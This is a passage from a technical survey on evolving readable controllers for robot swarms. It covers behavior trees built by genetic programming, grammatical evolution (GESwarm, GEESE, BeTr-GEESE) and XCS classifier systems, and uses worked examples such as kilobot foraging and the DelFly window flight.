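The second surprise involves a single number. One of the five layouts allows "not" in front of a condition. This is enough to express the efficient foraging strategy, and Ligot and colleagues wrote such a tree by hand. It could have these three branches:

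1. Explore until the floor is not gray.
2. Move towards the light until the floor is white.
3. Move away from the light until the floor is gray.

When an exploring robot enters the nest, the floor is already white, so the robot passes straight through the second branch and leaves. But the strategy works only if the probability in the condition under "not" is exactly 1. Ligot and colleagues report that a slightly lower value makes the behavior radically different and inefficient.

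The reason is that "not" turns a missed detection into a false alarm. Suppose the gray-floor condition is true with probability 0.99 when the floor is gray. At ten checks a second, it fails about once every ten seconds, and "not" turns that failure into a success. The robot then stops exploring in the middle of the gray area and heads for the nest without food. At 0.95, this happens about every two seconds. Lowering the probability of an ordinary black-floor condition from 1 to 0.99 has almost no effect, because a robot that misses the food patch at one check will almost certainly detect it at the next. To predict what the robot will do, a reader must therefore know both the size of a probability and its position in the tree. The search never found this strategy with 50,000 runs, probably because so few settings make it work.

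### What this means for the choice

Engineers who write controllers by hand have other reasons to prefer one form over another. *Coordinating Task Switching in a Robotics Multi-Agent System Using Behavior Trees* (2026) compares control architectures for a team of robots and chooses behavior trees because they are modular and easier to extend and maintain. These are good reasons if people will edit the controller for years, but they matter less if a team plans to rerun the search whenever the task changes.

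In automatic design, choosing the building blocks seems to matter at least as much as choosing between a tree and a state machine. "Move towards the light" is readable because a person wrote and named that behavior before the search began. Den Toom's evolved states have no such names, and each one is as hard to read as a small network. If a team has good modules but can run only a few thousand simulations, a restricted tree is probably the better choice. If the team can run more simulations and the robots must react to several events at once, a state machine is worth the extra search. A network makes most sense when nobody knows which behaviors the robots will need, but the team should then test it on physical robots early.

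| Form | Search cost | Performance | What a person can read from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (Clark and colleagues) | About 120 rounds from scratch | Equal to the state machine on open ground, worse among obstacles | Little from the weights, more from plots of inputs against outputs |
| Swarm network (EvoStick) | 50,000 runs in the main test | Best in simulated aggregation, worst on real robots in both tasks | The next action, after arithmetic with 50 weights |
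| State machine with evolved states (den Toom) | No clear saving over a network | Similar to a network | The transitions, which the robot may hardly ever use |
| State machine built from modules (Chocolate) | 10,000 runs to beat a simple strategy | Best at simulated foraging with 200,000 runs | Each behavior and all its exits |
| Restricted tree (Maple) | 1,000 to 5,000 runs to beat a simple strategy | Best with small budgets, similar to state machines on real robots | The order of behaviors and the one exit from each |
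| Tree with purpose-built modules (Cedrata) | Three search methods missed the communication strategies that people found | Good when people design the tree | Actions that can succeed or fail, but signals without preset meanings |

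## Evolving behavior trees with genetic programming

Maple's search only fills in a fixed tree layout, whereas genetic programming also searches for the layout. It breeds trees over many generations, and the results can have almost any size and shape. According to *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026), several studies have used this method to find trees that outperform manual designs, but experiments are still more common in video games than with robots.

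### From random trees to a finished controller

The engineer first chooses the actions and conditions that the search may use as leaves. Jones and colleagues gave their kilobots three movements (forward, left turn and right turn) and several conditions that compare two numbers.

Next, the engineer decides what the tree can sense and store. This information sits on a blackboard, a small table in the robot's memory that connects the tree to the sensors and motors. The kilobots' blackboard had ten entries. The tree could write to three, to set the motors, signal other kilobots or store a number on a scratchpad. The other seven recorded whether the robot had received a signal, was on food or was carrying food, how crowded its surroundings were, and how the crowding and the distances to the food and the nest were changing.

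Kilobots cannot sense direction, so they work together to estimate these distances. A robot in the food region broadcasts a distance of zero. A neighbor estimates its distance from the sender using the signal strength, adds this to the distance it received, and broadcasts the total. Each robot uses the chain of messages with the fewest links. If a robot's total shrinks as it moves, it is probably getting closer to the food. These built-in abilities help the robots a lot, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between the abilities they hard-code and those they hope will evolve.

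The algorithm then fills a population with random trees. In *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014) allowed up to six children per node and up to six levels below the root, and their first trees averaged about 5,000 nodes. In *Learning Behavior Trees with Genetic Programming in Unpredictable Environments*, Iovino, Styrud and colleagues (2020) started with trees of four nodes and let them grow.

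Scoring the trees takes most of the computing time. Iovino and colleagues evolved trees for a robot that had to pick up a cube and carry it to another table. When they scored the trees in a detailed physics simulator, the search took more than a month on a powerful gaming computer. Replacing the simulator with a simple state machine that gives the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities cut the time to minutes. The search needed about 400,000 trial runs, and the resulting trees also solved the task in the detailed simulator.

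After scoring, the algorithm picks parents and swaps subtrees between them. Any subtree fits in any position, because every node gives its parent the same kinds of reply. In this example, an asterisk marks the branch that changes places:

```
Parent A                            Parent B
selector                            selector
    sequence *                          sequence *
        on black floor?                     carrying food?
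        turn left                           steer towards the light
    drive straight                      stop

Child 1                             Child 2
selector                            selector
    sequence *                          sequence *
        carrying food?                      on black floor?
        steer towards the light             turn left
    drive straight                      stop
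```

A robot running parent A finds food but brings it home only by accident. With parent B, it stands still until it has food, so it never gets any. Child 1 is the foraging tree from earlier, and child 2 is useless. A search that bred only from the highest scorers would have discarded parent B, along with the branch that makes child 1 work. In a tournament, a weak tree can still become a parent if it is drawn against even weaker ones, which Iovino and colleagues give as a reason for using tournaments.

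Mutation adds material that neither parent had. In the kilobot search, each new tree had a 50 percent chance that one node would be replaced by a similar one and a 50 percent chance that one constant would change. Larger changes were rarer, with a 10 percent chance that a branch would shrink to a single leaf and a 5 percent chance that a new random branch would replace an old one. *SwarmCoDe* (2026), which evolves trees for foraging swarms together with the robots' hardware, uses a similar mix of 95 percent small mutations and 5 percent subtree replacements. *Automatic Robot Task Planning by Integrating Large Language Model with Genetic Programming* (2025) combines genetic programming with a language model.

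The algorithm then scores the new trees and repeats the cycle.

### Bloat

Swaps and mutations often leave nodes that can never affect the robot. Suppose a mutation adds "stop" below "drive straight" in child 1. The robot's behavior and score stay the same, because "drive straight" always returns running and the selector never reaches the new node. Selection therefore doesn't favor trees without it. Useless nodes can also protect a tree's descendants, since a random cut among them does no harm. As a result, trees tend to fill up with useless nodes. Researchers call this bloat, and it slows the search and makes the tree harder to read.

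However, repetition can be useful rather than bloat. When Iovino and colleagues made the robot's actions more likely to fail, the search produced trees with several copies of the same action, which gave the robot more chances to succeed. Removing the copies to simplify the tree would have made the robot less reliable.

Jones and colleagues restrained bloat because a kilobot has only 2 kilobytes of working memory. They set aside 1,024 bytes to store the tree and about 500 for the stack, the memory that the robot needs to keep its place while it works down the levels. They defined memory use as the larger of two fractions:

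r = max(tree size / 1,024, stack use / 500)

The factor k in the objective function is 1 while r is below 0.75, then falls linearly to 0 at r = 1. For example, a tree of 896 bytes has an r of 0.875 and loses half its score. The limits allow about 140 nodes of average size, or about 30 levels.

This penalty ensures that the tree fits on the robot, but it does not reward simplicity below the threshold. Jones and colleagues' winning tree takes up only about 120 bytes, based on the node sizes they list. It could have been several times larger without lowering its score, so the penalty does not explain why it was small enough to read.

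Other teams discouraged growth in trees of every size. Iovino and colleagues subtracted half a point per node, compared with a reward of 100 points for delivering the cube. They also ruled out some pointless structures, such as two identical conditions side by side. Scheper and colleagues went further and sometimes accepted a worse tree because it was smaller. The runner-up in a tournament became the parent if it had fewer nodes than the winner. Their average tree grew to about 7,000 nodes at first but had fewer than 150 by the end. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* points out that such restrictions can speed up learning but may not suit every task.

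### Reading the kilobot tree

The best of the 25 kilobot searches did much better than the typical one, apparently because of an improvement it found around generation 30. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithm was not exploring very effectively. The winning tree scored 0.104 during the search, 0.075 when retested in 200 new simulations, and 0.058 on real robots, so the larger drop occurred within simulation. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favors trees that scored well by chance, so a team should retest the winner in simulation before attributing a drop in score to the reality gap.

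The tree had 24 nodes. Jones and colleagues simplified it by hand to 18, which in plain words are:

```
selector with memory
    sequence with memory
        condition: outside the food region?
        action: forward
    sequence with memory
        action: turn left
        condition: food getting no closer?
        action: forward
        action: turn left
        action: forward
        condition: food getting no closer?
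        action: forward
        action: forward
    sequence with memory
        action: turn left
        repeat up to 5 times
            condition: nest closer by over 58.5 mm since last update?
        action: turn left
```

The first clause moves a kilobot forward while it is outside the food region. When the robot enters the food region, this clause fails and the second one uses left turns and forward movements to bring it back out. The first clause then drives the robot straight ahead again, and it will probably reach the nest. Nothing in the tree steers the robot towards the nest or checks whether it is carrying food.

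The third clause runs when the second one fails, for example when the robot is moving back towards the food, and adds some turning to the left. Jones and colleagues explain that the third clause's condition always fails, because a kilobot cannot move 59 mm in the half second between updates.

That explanation may be wrong. The blackboard holds the change in an estimated distance, averaged over five updates, and the estimate depends on messages from other robots. Outside the two regions, a kilobot that receives no messages uses a default of 500 mm. If a neighbor then connects it to the nest by a 150 mm chain, the estimate drops by 350 mm and the average by 70 mm in a single update. Under the paper's formulas, the condition would then be true, and the robot would make one more left turn.

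The hand-simplified tree may also behave differently from the evolved one. The evolved tree checks three times whether the food is getting closer, and the simplified one checks only twice. The robot moves forward between the first and second checks, so the second uses new readings and could give a different result. Neither point matters much for foraging. Still, the tree is tiny and the people reading it had built the whole system, which suggests that trees are harder to read correctly than they look.

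Even someone who read the tree correctly would not know how the swarm would behave, as Jones and colleagues concede. One reason is that what a robot does under this tree depends on where the other robots are, as the second clause shows. A lone kilobot detects a change in its distance from the food only at the edge of the food region. When neighbors pass on messages, it can also detect a change elsewhere, and the same clause then moves it away from food more generally.

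The five best trees from different searches used different blackboard entries and node types, with no obvious connection to their scores, so a reader gets little help from the runners-up. A team that reruns the search may have to interpret the new tree from scratch. Jones (2020), in *Onboard Evolution of Human-Understandable Behaviour Trees for Robot Swarms*, later developed automatic tools for simplifying larger trees, such as the 134-node tree from the frisbee experiment.

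### A tree for a flapping-wing robot

Scheper and colleagues used what they learned from reading a behavior tree to repair a controller. Their robot, the DelFly Explorer, weighs 20 grams, flies by flapping its wings and carries two small cameras. It had to find an 80 cm wide window in one wall of a room and fly through it. The tree controlled only the steering. Its blackboard contained the window's position in the image, a measure of how clearly the robot detected a window, two measures of how near the surroundings were, and the rudder setting.

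A flight scored 1 if the robot got through the window. Otherwise it scored 1 / (1 + 3e), where e is the robot's final distance from the window in meters, so a flight that ended a meter away scored 0.25. The search ran for 150 generations of 100 trees each. The best final tree had 32 nodes, and only 8 were left after the researchers removed those with no effect.

These eight nodes make the robot turn gently right by default, sharply right near a wall, and moderately left when it detects a window. In 250 simulated flights, the robot got through the window 88 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a larger tree that the researchers designed by hand. With the hand-designed tree, the robot could turn either way at a wall and sometimes got trapped in a corner. The evolved tree never used the window's position in the image, so the robot sometimes drifted to one side and lost sight of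 the window.

At first, neither tree worked on the real robot. The researchers tried to adjust only the final approach, but this failed because the way the robot avoids walls determines the angle at which it reaches the window. They then compared each part of the evolved tree's behavior with the simulation and made three changes:

- They relaxed the threshold for detecting a window, because the real cameras never produced a signal as clear as the simulated one.
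- They changed the distance at which the robot turns away from a wall. It had been about 4 meters in the 8-meter simulated room, so they aimed for about 2.5 meters in the real room, which was 5 meters wide.
- They scaled down the turns, because the real robot turned more tightly than the simulated one.

This took about three flights of three minutes each, while the designed tree needed eight. A person controlled the altitude throughout. In the final tests, the evolved tree succeeded in 14 of 26 flights (54 percent) and the designed tree in 12 of 26 (46 percent). The difference is too small to show which tree is better.

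The repair is more convincing than the comparison. Understanding the parts of the tree helped the researchers turn a controller that did not work into one that worked about half the time. But they also relied on the simulated flight paths to choose the new settings, and did not test how long adjusting a neural network for the same task would take. The tree also controlled only one robot, so its readers did not have to predict interactions between robots.

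### Trees that supervise a swarm

*Evolving behaviour trees for supervisory control of robot swarms* (Hogg, Hauert and colleagues, 2020) used one tree to direct a whole simulated swarm, as a human operator might. Ten robots had to find objectives in an area 40 meters square. This supervisor received only the average position of the robots and how far apart they were. It could command them to spread out in all directions or towards one of eight compass points. The team limited trees to 35 nodes and evolved one for each of 15 combinations of map and objectives.

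The team animated a tree during a simulation, using colors to show which nodes were succeeding or failing, and explained one strategy in four phases. On a map divided into three corridors, the tree first sends the swarm west. When the swarm's average position has moved far enough north, the tree sends the swarm east. Once the robots reach the eastern side, it sends them south, and then west again when they are no longer spread too widely.

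This tree comes closer to describing the swarm outcome than a tree for one robot does, because its conditions are about the group, but it still omits an important part of the strategy. When the order to go east arrives, some robots are in the top corridor and others are in the middle one, so the swarm explores both at once. No node specifies this split, which results from the walls and the way the robots repel each other. Hogg and colleagues describe such splits as useful but not obvious. They call the strategy very easy to understand, but their explanation draws on the simulation as well as the tree. An operator who had only the tree might well miss the split.

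### Trees built from other trees

Montague, Hart and colleagues, in *A Quality-Diversity Approach to Evolving a Repertoire of Diverse Behaviour-Trees*, evolved a library of behavior trees that perform simple skills for nine simulated robots. The skills were going to food, going to the nest and gathering close to other robots. The MAP-Elites method sorted the trees into a 512-cell grid according to how much the robots moved forwards or backwards, which way they turned, and how many conditions the tree ran for each action. Each cell kept up to three of its best trees, so the library could contain many different ways to perform the same skill.

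This produced more variety than ordinary genetic programming without making the best trees worse. In one run, it stored 305 trees just for going to food. The researchers name readability as an advantage over neural networks but do not analyze any evolved trees to demonstrate it. A library of this size would also take a long time to read, even if each tree were clear.

Variety can also be a goal in itself. *Real-time Learning and Evolution in Robotic Art Installations* (2026) describes Vessels, a group of 10 to 20 floating robots meant to resemble the social life of animals in their behavior. A behavior tree handles decisions such as avoiding obstacles, and a genetic algorithm varies how each robot behaves. The algorithm searches for a range of related behaviors rather than the single highest-scoring one.

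In their 2024 study, Montague and colleagues added three opposite skills, such as going away from food, and used the library to build foraging controllers. The leaves of the upper tree were now whole evolved trees with names like "go to food". Its only conditions were whether the robot was on food, in the nest or carrying food. These controllers delivered more food than trees built directly from wheel movements when both methods had the same computing time. The best results came from libraries with eight versions of each skill.

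To show that the result was readable, the researchers printed one upper tree, removed its useless nodes by hand and described the rest in words. A robot that has food goes away from the food region. If it still has the food and is not in the nest, it then goes to food. A robot without food moves away from its neighbors. This seems backwards, since a robot that already has food has no reason to get more, while one without food is never told to look for it.

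The upper tree is easy to put into words, but even Montague and colleagues, who evolved it, could only guess why it works. They speculate that "go to food" serves here only to push the robot forwards or backwards. The skill is named after the goal that the search rewarded when evolving it, over 20-second trials, and the name does not guarantee what the skill will do in another situation. To find out, a reader would have to examine the smaller tree that defines the skill or watch the robots.

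## Evolving rules and trees from a grammar

Grammatical evolution works on strings of integers, and a grammar turns each string into a controller, whereas genetic programming recombines pieces of the tree directly. The designer supplies the grammar, which is a short list of rules for writing controllers. These rules determine which words a controller can contain and how they fit together. Researchers have used grammatical evolution to produce rule sets, state machines and behavior trees for swarms.

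### From integers to rules

This five-line grammar can produce rule sets for the foraging robot:

```
RULES      ->  RULE  |  RULE RULES
RULE       ->  if CONDITION, then ACTION
CONDITION  ->  TEST  |  TEST and CONDITION
TEST       ->  carrying food  |  not carrying food  |  on black floor
ACTION     ->  steer towards the light  |  drive straight  |  stop
```

The words in capitals are placeholders, and vertical bars separate the choices for replacing them. The choices are numbered from 0, so choice 2 for TEST is "on black floor".

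Suppose the string is 19, 44, 87, 66, 122, 38, 208, 94. The algorithm starts with RULES and always replaces the leftmost placeholder. It divides the next unused integer by the number of choices and uses the remainder to pick one. Taking the remainder is called modulo, or mod.

1. RULES has two choices. 19 mod 2 is 1, so RULES becomes "RULE RULES".
2. RULE has only one choice, so it becomes "if CONDITION, then ACTION" without using up an integer.
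3. CONDITION has two choices. 44 mod 2 is 0, so it becomes TEST.
4. TEST has three choices. 87 mod 3 is 0, which gives "carrying food".
5. ACTION has three choices. 66 mod 3 is 0, which gives "steer towards the light".
6. The remaining RULES becomes a single RULE, because 122 mod 2 is 0. The last three integers fill it in the same way.

The result is a working foraging controller:

*If carrying food, then steer towards the light. If not carrying food, then drive straight.*

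If the integers run out too early, the algorithm can return to the start of the string and reuse them. *Probabilistic Structured Grammatical Evolution* (2022) explains that a string counts as invalid if placeholders remain after a set number of restarts. The rest of the search works as in genetic programming, except that swaps and mutations act on the strings.

### What one changed integer does

If a mutation changes the second integer from 44 to 45, CONDITION becomes "TEST and CONDITION". The first rule now needs an extra test, so every integer from the fourth onwards fills a different placeholder:

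| Integer | Original string | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | more than one rule | more than one rule |
| 44 or 45 | a single test | a test and a further condition |
| 87 | carrying food | carrying food |
| 66 | steer towards the light | a single test |
| 122 | one last rule | on black floor |
| 38 | a single test | stop |
| 208 | not carrying food | one last rule |
| 94 | drive straight | a single test |
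| 19 again | not needed | not carrying food |
| 45 again | not needed | steer towards the light |

*If carrying food and on black floor, then stop. If not carrying food, then steer towards the light.*

A robot with this controller drives to the lamp and stays there, or stops permanently in a food patch on the way, so it never delivers anything. A small change in the string can cause a large change in the program, a property researchers call low locality.

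Changing the last integer from 94 to 97, however, has no effect, because both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. This is an example of high redundancy, where many strings produce the same program. Longer strings make the redundancy worse. If the string had 100 integers, this controller would leave 92 unused, and changing any of those would have no effect.

Both properties slow the search. A contribution to the abstracts volume Evo* 2022 cites a study in which 90 percent of mutations had no effect on the program, while the rest often produced children very unlike their parents. Evolution relies on children keeping most of what made their parents successful, so a search like this starts to resemble random guessing.

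One remedy, structured grammatical evolution, keeps a separate list of integers for each placeholder. The change from 44 to 45 could then have altered the conditions, but neither of the two actions. *Co-evolutionary Probabilistic Structured Grammatical Evolution* (2022) states that this variant performs better. Evolving trees directly also avoids much of the problem. However, *Automating the Design of Multigrid Methods with Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2023), which compares the methods for a different kind of software, states that it is generally impossible to predict which will do better.

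### GESwarm

Ferrante, Duenez-Guzman and colleagues (2013) applied grammatical evolution to swarms in a method called GESwarm. They evolved a foraging strategy in a realistic simulator and compared it with a handwritten controller on performance, scalability and flexibility. They found that the evolved behaviors could outperform the handwritten controller, though the significance of this result depends on how good that controller was.

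A GESwarm controller is a set of rules, each with three parts. The preconditions are facts about the robot's surroundings or memory. The behaviors are the movements during which the rule applies. The actions are immediate steps, such as picking up an item or switching to another movement, and the robot takes them with a probability that the search can adjust. A rule of this form might be:

*If at the source and carrying an item, while driving towards the light, then with probability 0.8 switch to driving away from the light.*

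The robot goes through all its rules in order instead of stopping at the first that applies, so a reader has to check whether a later rule undoes the effect of an earlier one.

### Division of labor on a slope

Some leafcutter ants divide the work of harvesting leaves from a tree. "Droppers" cut pieces and let them fall to the ground, and "collectors" carry them to the nest. In *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015) used GESwarm to test whether identical robots could evolve the same division of labor.

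Four simulated robots had to bring items down to a nest from a source at the top of an 8-degree slope. They drove at 15 cm a second on flat ground but only 1.5 cm a second uphill. An item dropped on the slope slid down at a meter a second and stopped in a "cache" area at the bottom, so a robot that stayed at the top and dropped items could save a lot of climbing.

The researchers first wrote three strategies by hand. Droppers stayed at the top of the slope, collectors at the bottom, and generalists carried items all the way from the source to the nest. They simulated every mix of four robots for 5,000 seconds, ten times each. On the slope, two droppers and two collectors did best, averaging 144.1 items. In a flat arena of the same size, four generalists did best, averaging 120.2.

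They then evolved rule sets from simpler parts. The robots could drive towards the light, drive away from it, move randomly, and pick up or drop items. They could detect which area they were in and whether they were carrying something. All four robots in a group had the same rules, and the objective function counted only the items the group delivered. Each of the 22 searches ran for 2,000 generations of 100 groups, with three simulations per group. In total, the searches ran about 13 million simulations and took three months on a computer cluster.

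In 13 of the 22 searches, the final robots passed most items from one robot to another on the way to the nest. None of the searches in the flat arena produced this division of labor. The best evolved rule set for the slope delivered 135 items on average, compared with 144.1 for the best handwritten mix. Ferrante and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant, but their test value of 2.01 was just below the usual threshold of about 2.02 for samples of this size.

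### Reading the rules and watching the robots

The eight best rule sets had between 4 and 11 rules, few enough for a person to read. The rules help explain how robots change jobs. In the controller that Ferrante and colleagues describe in most detail, a robot working at the source switches to the cache with a certain probability. A robot on its way up from the nest takes an item from the cache if it finds one, and otherwise continues to the source. Biologists call such coordination through changes in the environment stigmergy.

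The researchers could also rule out an explanation used in many models of insect colonies, that an individual takes up a task once the need for it passes a threshold. Three of the eight rule sets used a memory variable that could have supported such a mechanism, but none had evolved it.

No rule assigns a robot to a role or sets the number of droppers, so the division of labor became visible only when the robots ran. By tracking positions, the researchers found that in a typical run all four robots first went to the source, and that after 500 to 1,000 seconds two were dropping items and two were collecting them. They also had to measure the share of items that more than one robot handled, which averaged 92 percent for the eight best rule sets.

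A reader could use the switching probability to estimate how long a robot stays at the source. But how soon the robot returns depends on whether it finds items in the cache, which depends on what the other robots have dropped and collected. The number of droppers at any moment results from this feedback between robots.

Measurements also showed that two evolved rule sets led to few deliveries, despite a high degree of division of labor and reasonably fast robots, because the robots kept dropping items and picking them up again all over the arena. The researchers had to run the eight best rule sets on 20 robots in a proportionally larger arena to find out that deliveries per robot fell in a larger swarm. Total deliveries rose by a factor of 4.4 on average, while a factor of 5 would have meant no loss per robot.

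A later simulation of ants, *Evolution of self-organised division of labour driven by stigmergy in leaf-cutter ants*, also suggests that the environment matters. Small, independent changes in the probabilities of picking up and dropping leaves reliably led to division of labor when the ants foraged in trees, even though all the ants in a colony were alike. Someone who read those probabilities without knowing about the tree would have little reason to expect the ants to split into two groups of workers.

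### Evolving trees inside the swarm

In the experiments above, the search took place outside the swarm, and the researchers copied each candidate onto all the robots. *GEESE* (Neupane, Goodrich and Mercer, 2018) moved the evolution into the swarm. Each simulated robot has its own string of integers and passes copies to robots it meets. Once it has collected enough strings, it breeds new ones and adopts one as its controller. On a foraging task, this method outperformed both a handwritten solution and ordinary grammatical evolution.

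In 2019, Neupane and Goodrich replaced GEESE's state machines with behavior trees (*Learning Swarm Behaviors using Grammatical Evolution and Behavior Trees*). They tested the result, GEESE-BT, on foraging, jointly moving heavy objects, and clearing debris from around the nest. Their first grammar offered 28 basic behaviors, but useful combinations rarely evolved, so they combined some by hand into behaviors such as "move towards", reducing the total to 21. The score also had to reward robots for visiting new places and carrying things, because rewarding only the final result gave the search too little guidance.

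The evolved swarms beat a handwritten tree on all three tasks, but the comparison favored them. Only behaviors that had succeeded during evolution entered the final test. The evolved swarms also used a mixture of trees, while every robot in the handwritten swarm had the same one. Neupane and Goodrich see this diversity as essential, and copies of their single best evolved tree did worse than a mixture. But the comparison doesn't show whether a mixture of handwritten trees would have done just as well.

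Neupane and Goodrich divided one evolved foraging tree into four phases: picking up food, dropping it, exploring, and travelling from the nest to a food site. They interpret the tree as making a robot drop its food when objects are nearby, which may happen away from the nest, and they acknowledge that this behavior is imperfect. Someone who read only this tree could expect a poor forager, yet mixtures of such trees outperformed a tree modeled on foraging in nature. To predict the swarm outcome, a reader would need to know all the trees in the mixture, how common each one is, and how the robots affect each other. Neupane and Goodrich describe the evolved tree as readable, but they call this a subjective observation and leave measuring readability to future work.

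### Trees with preconditions and postconditions

Neupane and Goodrich (2022), in *Efficiently Evolving Swarm Behaviors Using Grammatical Evolution With PPA-style Behavior Trees*, changed the grammar so that each action comes with conditions that explain when to take it and when it is finished. They call this method BeTr-GEESE, pronounced "better geese". Its skill for picking up food has this layout:

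```
selector
    postcondition: already carrying food?
    sequence
        precondition: is there food to pick up?
        action: pick up food
```

The postcondition should be true once the action has succeeded, so a robot that already has food does not try to pick up more. The grammar builds larger trees from subtrees with this layout. It can also replace the precondition with a constraint, such as "can move", or use both.

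The conditions also provide a score that works for different tasks:

new score = 0.9 × old score + D + E + B

D is the share of the available behaviors that the tree uses, and E is the number of places the robot has visited. B adds a point when a postcondition succeeds and another when the whole tree succeeds, and subtracts two when a constraint fails. A designer no longer has to write a special reward for food or debris.

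A swarm of 100 simulated robots had 12,000 time steps to forage or to clear debris from around the nest. A run succeeded if the swarm brought in more than 80 percent of the food or moved more than 80 percent of the debris past a boundary. Neupane and Goodrich report that BeTr-GEESE succeeded in 75 percent of 64 runs, with the two tasks combined. GEESE-BT succeeded in 9.3 percent.

These successes depended on the robots continuing to evolve. When the researchers stopped the evolution and gave all 100 robots the best tree, the swarm failed at both tasks. When they gave the robots a mixture of high-scoring trees instead, the swarm brought back less than 1 percent of the food. This is because 97.8 percent of the 3,235 different trees that evolved over 100 experiments had just one subtree, and foraging requires at least four: exploring to find the food, picking it up, bringing it to the nest and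 dropping it there.

While evolution was running, a robot could do the whole job by changing trees. Neupane and Goodrich (2024), in *Resilient swarm behaviors via online evolution and behavior fusion*, mapped where robots adopted each behavior. Robots tended to adopt the trees for picking up and dropping things around the food site and the nest, where they could get the tree they needed next from other robots. When robots passed on their strings less often, they kept the same tree for too long and collected less food.

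A person could read one of these trees in seconds and correctly conclude that a robot with that tree cannot forage, but they might then wrongly conclude that the swarm cannot forage either. They would be missing the procedure for exchanging strings, which is part of the evolutionary algorithm and does not appear in any tree. This case is unusual because most swarms have fixed controllers.

Neupane and Goodrich also tried joining trees from several robots under one root. This improved the swarm's performance after evolution had stopped, but they still considered it unsatisfactory. Their 2024 method, Multi-GEESE, adds conditions that activate or suppress each behavior, so that robots with fixed controllers can combine several skills.

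### What the designer's words contribute

A grammar can guarantee that a controller is well-formed, but not that it makes sense. The five-line grammar above can produce "if carrying food and not carrying food, then stop", a rule that never applies. The BeTr-GEESE grammar gives every subtree a postcondition, but does not check whether the action can achieve it. For example, it allows a subtree with the postcondition "has visited the nest" and the action "pick up food". A reader who trusts the layout would assume that the robot picks up food in order to visit the nest, when the search paired the two by chance.

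The grammar also allows a dummy postcondition that always succeeds. Under the usual rules for a selector, a subtree with this dummy succeeds immediately without running its action. It may earn points if the scoring software counts the dummy as a successful postcondition.

As with the ready-made modules of Maple and Chocolate, much of the readability comes from words that the designer supplied. If "steer towards the light" were renamed "A1" and every other test and action got a similar label, the search would still find the same integers, but the first rule would read "if T1, then A1". That rule would be almost meaningless until someone worked out the labels by observing what each test and action does, though its structure would then have some value.

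The effect of a named behavior also depends on the arena. "Drive towards the light" takes our foraging robot home, but in the slope experiment the light was beyond the source, so the same behavior took robots away from the nest and towards the items.

Designers also have to decide how much each word in the grammar should cover. Large units such as "dropper" and "collector" make a controller short and the search easy, but they also mean that a person has already solved most of the problem. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) evolves Python code for a simulated contest over a computer network and includes several versions of a grammar, all of which produce valid code. In three of them, the designers fixed whether the program targets the newest computer on its list, the oldest or a random one. The basic version leaves that choice to the search.

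Writing a grammar requires knowledge of the task and takes more effort as the task becomes more complex, as Iovino, Styrud and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Framework for Learning Behavior Trees in Collaborative Robotic Applications*. Samarasinghe (2018) tries to reduce the designer's influence by building swarm rules from smaller components, such as basic actions, parameters and logical connectives. This gives the search more freedom, but the reader has to work out what each combination does. The memory variables in the slope experiment have the same drawback because their meaning evolved along with the rules. To find out what a variable stands for, the reader has to trace every rule that changes or checks it.

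## Learning if-then rules with classifier systems

The searches described so far score whole controllers, so a rule survives only as part of a controller that did well. In a learning classifier system, the controller is a set of rules called classifiers, and each rule has its own score, which the system updates from reward while the robot drives. Each classifier looks as readable as a rule evolved from a grammar. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014) traces these systems to John Holland, who published the first one in 1976 and also invented the genetic algorithm.

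### One cycle

Suppose the foraging robot has four yes-or-no sensors, in this order: carrying food, light brighter on the left, light brighter on the right, another robot close by. The string 1011 then describes a robot that is carrying food, has the light on its right and is near another robot. A rule's condition is a string of the same length, in which the wildcard # matches either digit. The condition 1#1# matches 1011 and three other strings, and means "carrying food, with the light on the right".

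Wildcards let one rule cover many situations. Studley's doctoral thesis, *Learning Classifier Systems for Multi-objective Robot Control*, describes a box-pushing robot with 18 sensor bits and five actions. A table with a value for every combination of situation and action would need about 1.3 million entries. A single rule with 15 wildcards covers 32,768 situations.

In XCS, the best-known classifier system, each rule also carries a predicted payoff, which estimates how much reward its action will lead to, and a fitness, which reflects how reliable that prediction has been. Suppose four rules match 1011:

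| Condition | Action | Predicted payoff | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1#1# | turn right | 800 | 0.6 |
| #01# | turn right | 500 | 0.2 |
| 1### | drive straight | 900 | 0.02 |
| ##11 | drive straight | 400 | 0.3 |

The system has to turn these into one decision. *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (2020) describes the method as a fitness-weighted mixing of the matching rules' predictions, which works out as follows:

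turn right = (0.6 × 800 + 0.2 × 500) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 725

drive straight = (0.02 × 900 + 0.3 × 400) / (0.02 + 0.3) = 431

The robot turns right, although the rule with the highest predicted payoff proposed driving straight.

The two rules that proposed turning right now learn from the result. *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (2015) gives the update as:

new p = p + β(R − p)

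Here p is the predicted payoff, β is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and R is what the action turned out to be worth, which is any immediate reward plus a discount factor times the value of the best action in the next situation. Suppose a delivery earns 1,000, but the robot has not reached the nest yet, so the immediate reward is 0. If the best next action is worth 900 and the discount factor is 0.9, R is 810. With β at 0.2, the prediction of #01# rises from 500 to 500 + 0.2 × 310 = 562, and that of 1#1# rises from 800 to 802. The other two predictions stay the same because the robot did not drive straight. Over many trips, these updates spread the value of a delivery back to the turns that made it possible.

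Every so often, a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the fitter ones that proposed the chosen action. For example, swapping everything after the first character of 1#1# and #01# produces 101# and ##1#, both with the action "turn right". Mutation can then change single characters. When the list exceeds its size limit, the system deletes rules, and weak ones are more likely to be deleted. If no rule matches the current situation, the system creates a matching rule with some random wildcards and a random action.

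### Why XCS rewards accuracy

Many earlier classifier systems used payoff itself as fitness, which favored rules like 1### with the action "drive straight". Suppose driving straight with food is worth 950 when the lamp is ahead and 450 when it is to one side. If the lamp is ahead nine times out of ten, the rule's prediction settles at about 900. When the lamp is on the right, turning is worth 800, but a system that chooses the action with the higher prediction sends the robot straight past the lamp and also breeds more rules like this one.

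Stewart Wilson's XCS, published in 1995, bases fitness on how accurate the prediction is. Each rule keeps a running average ε of its prediction errors. Its accuracy is 1 as long as ε is no greater than a tolerance ε₀, and above that it is:

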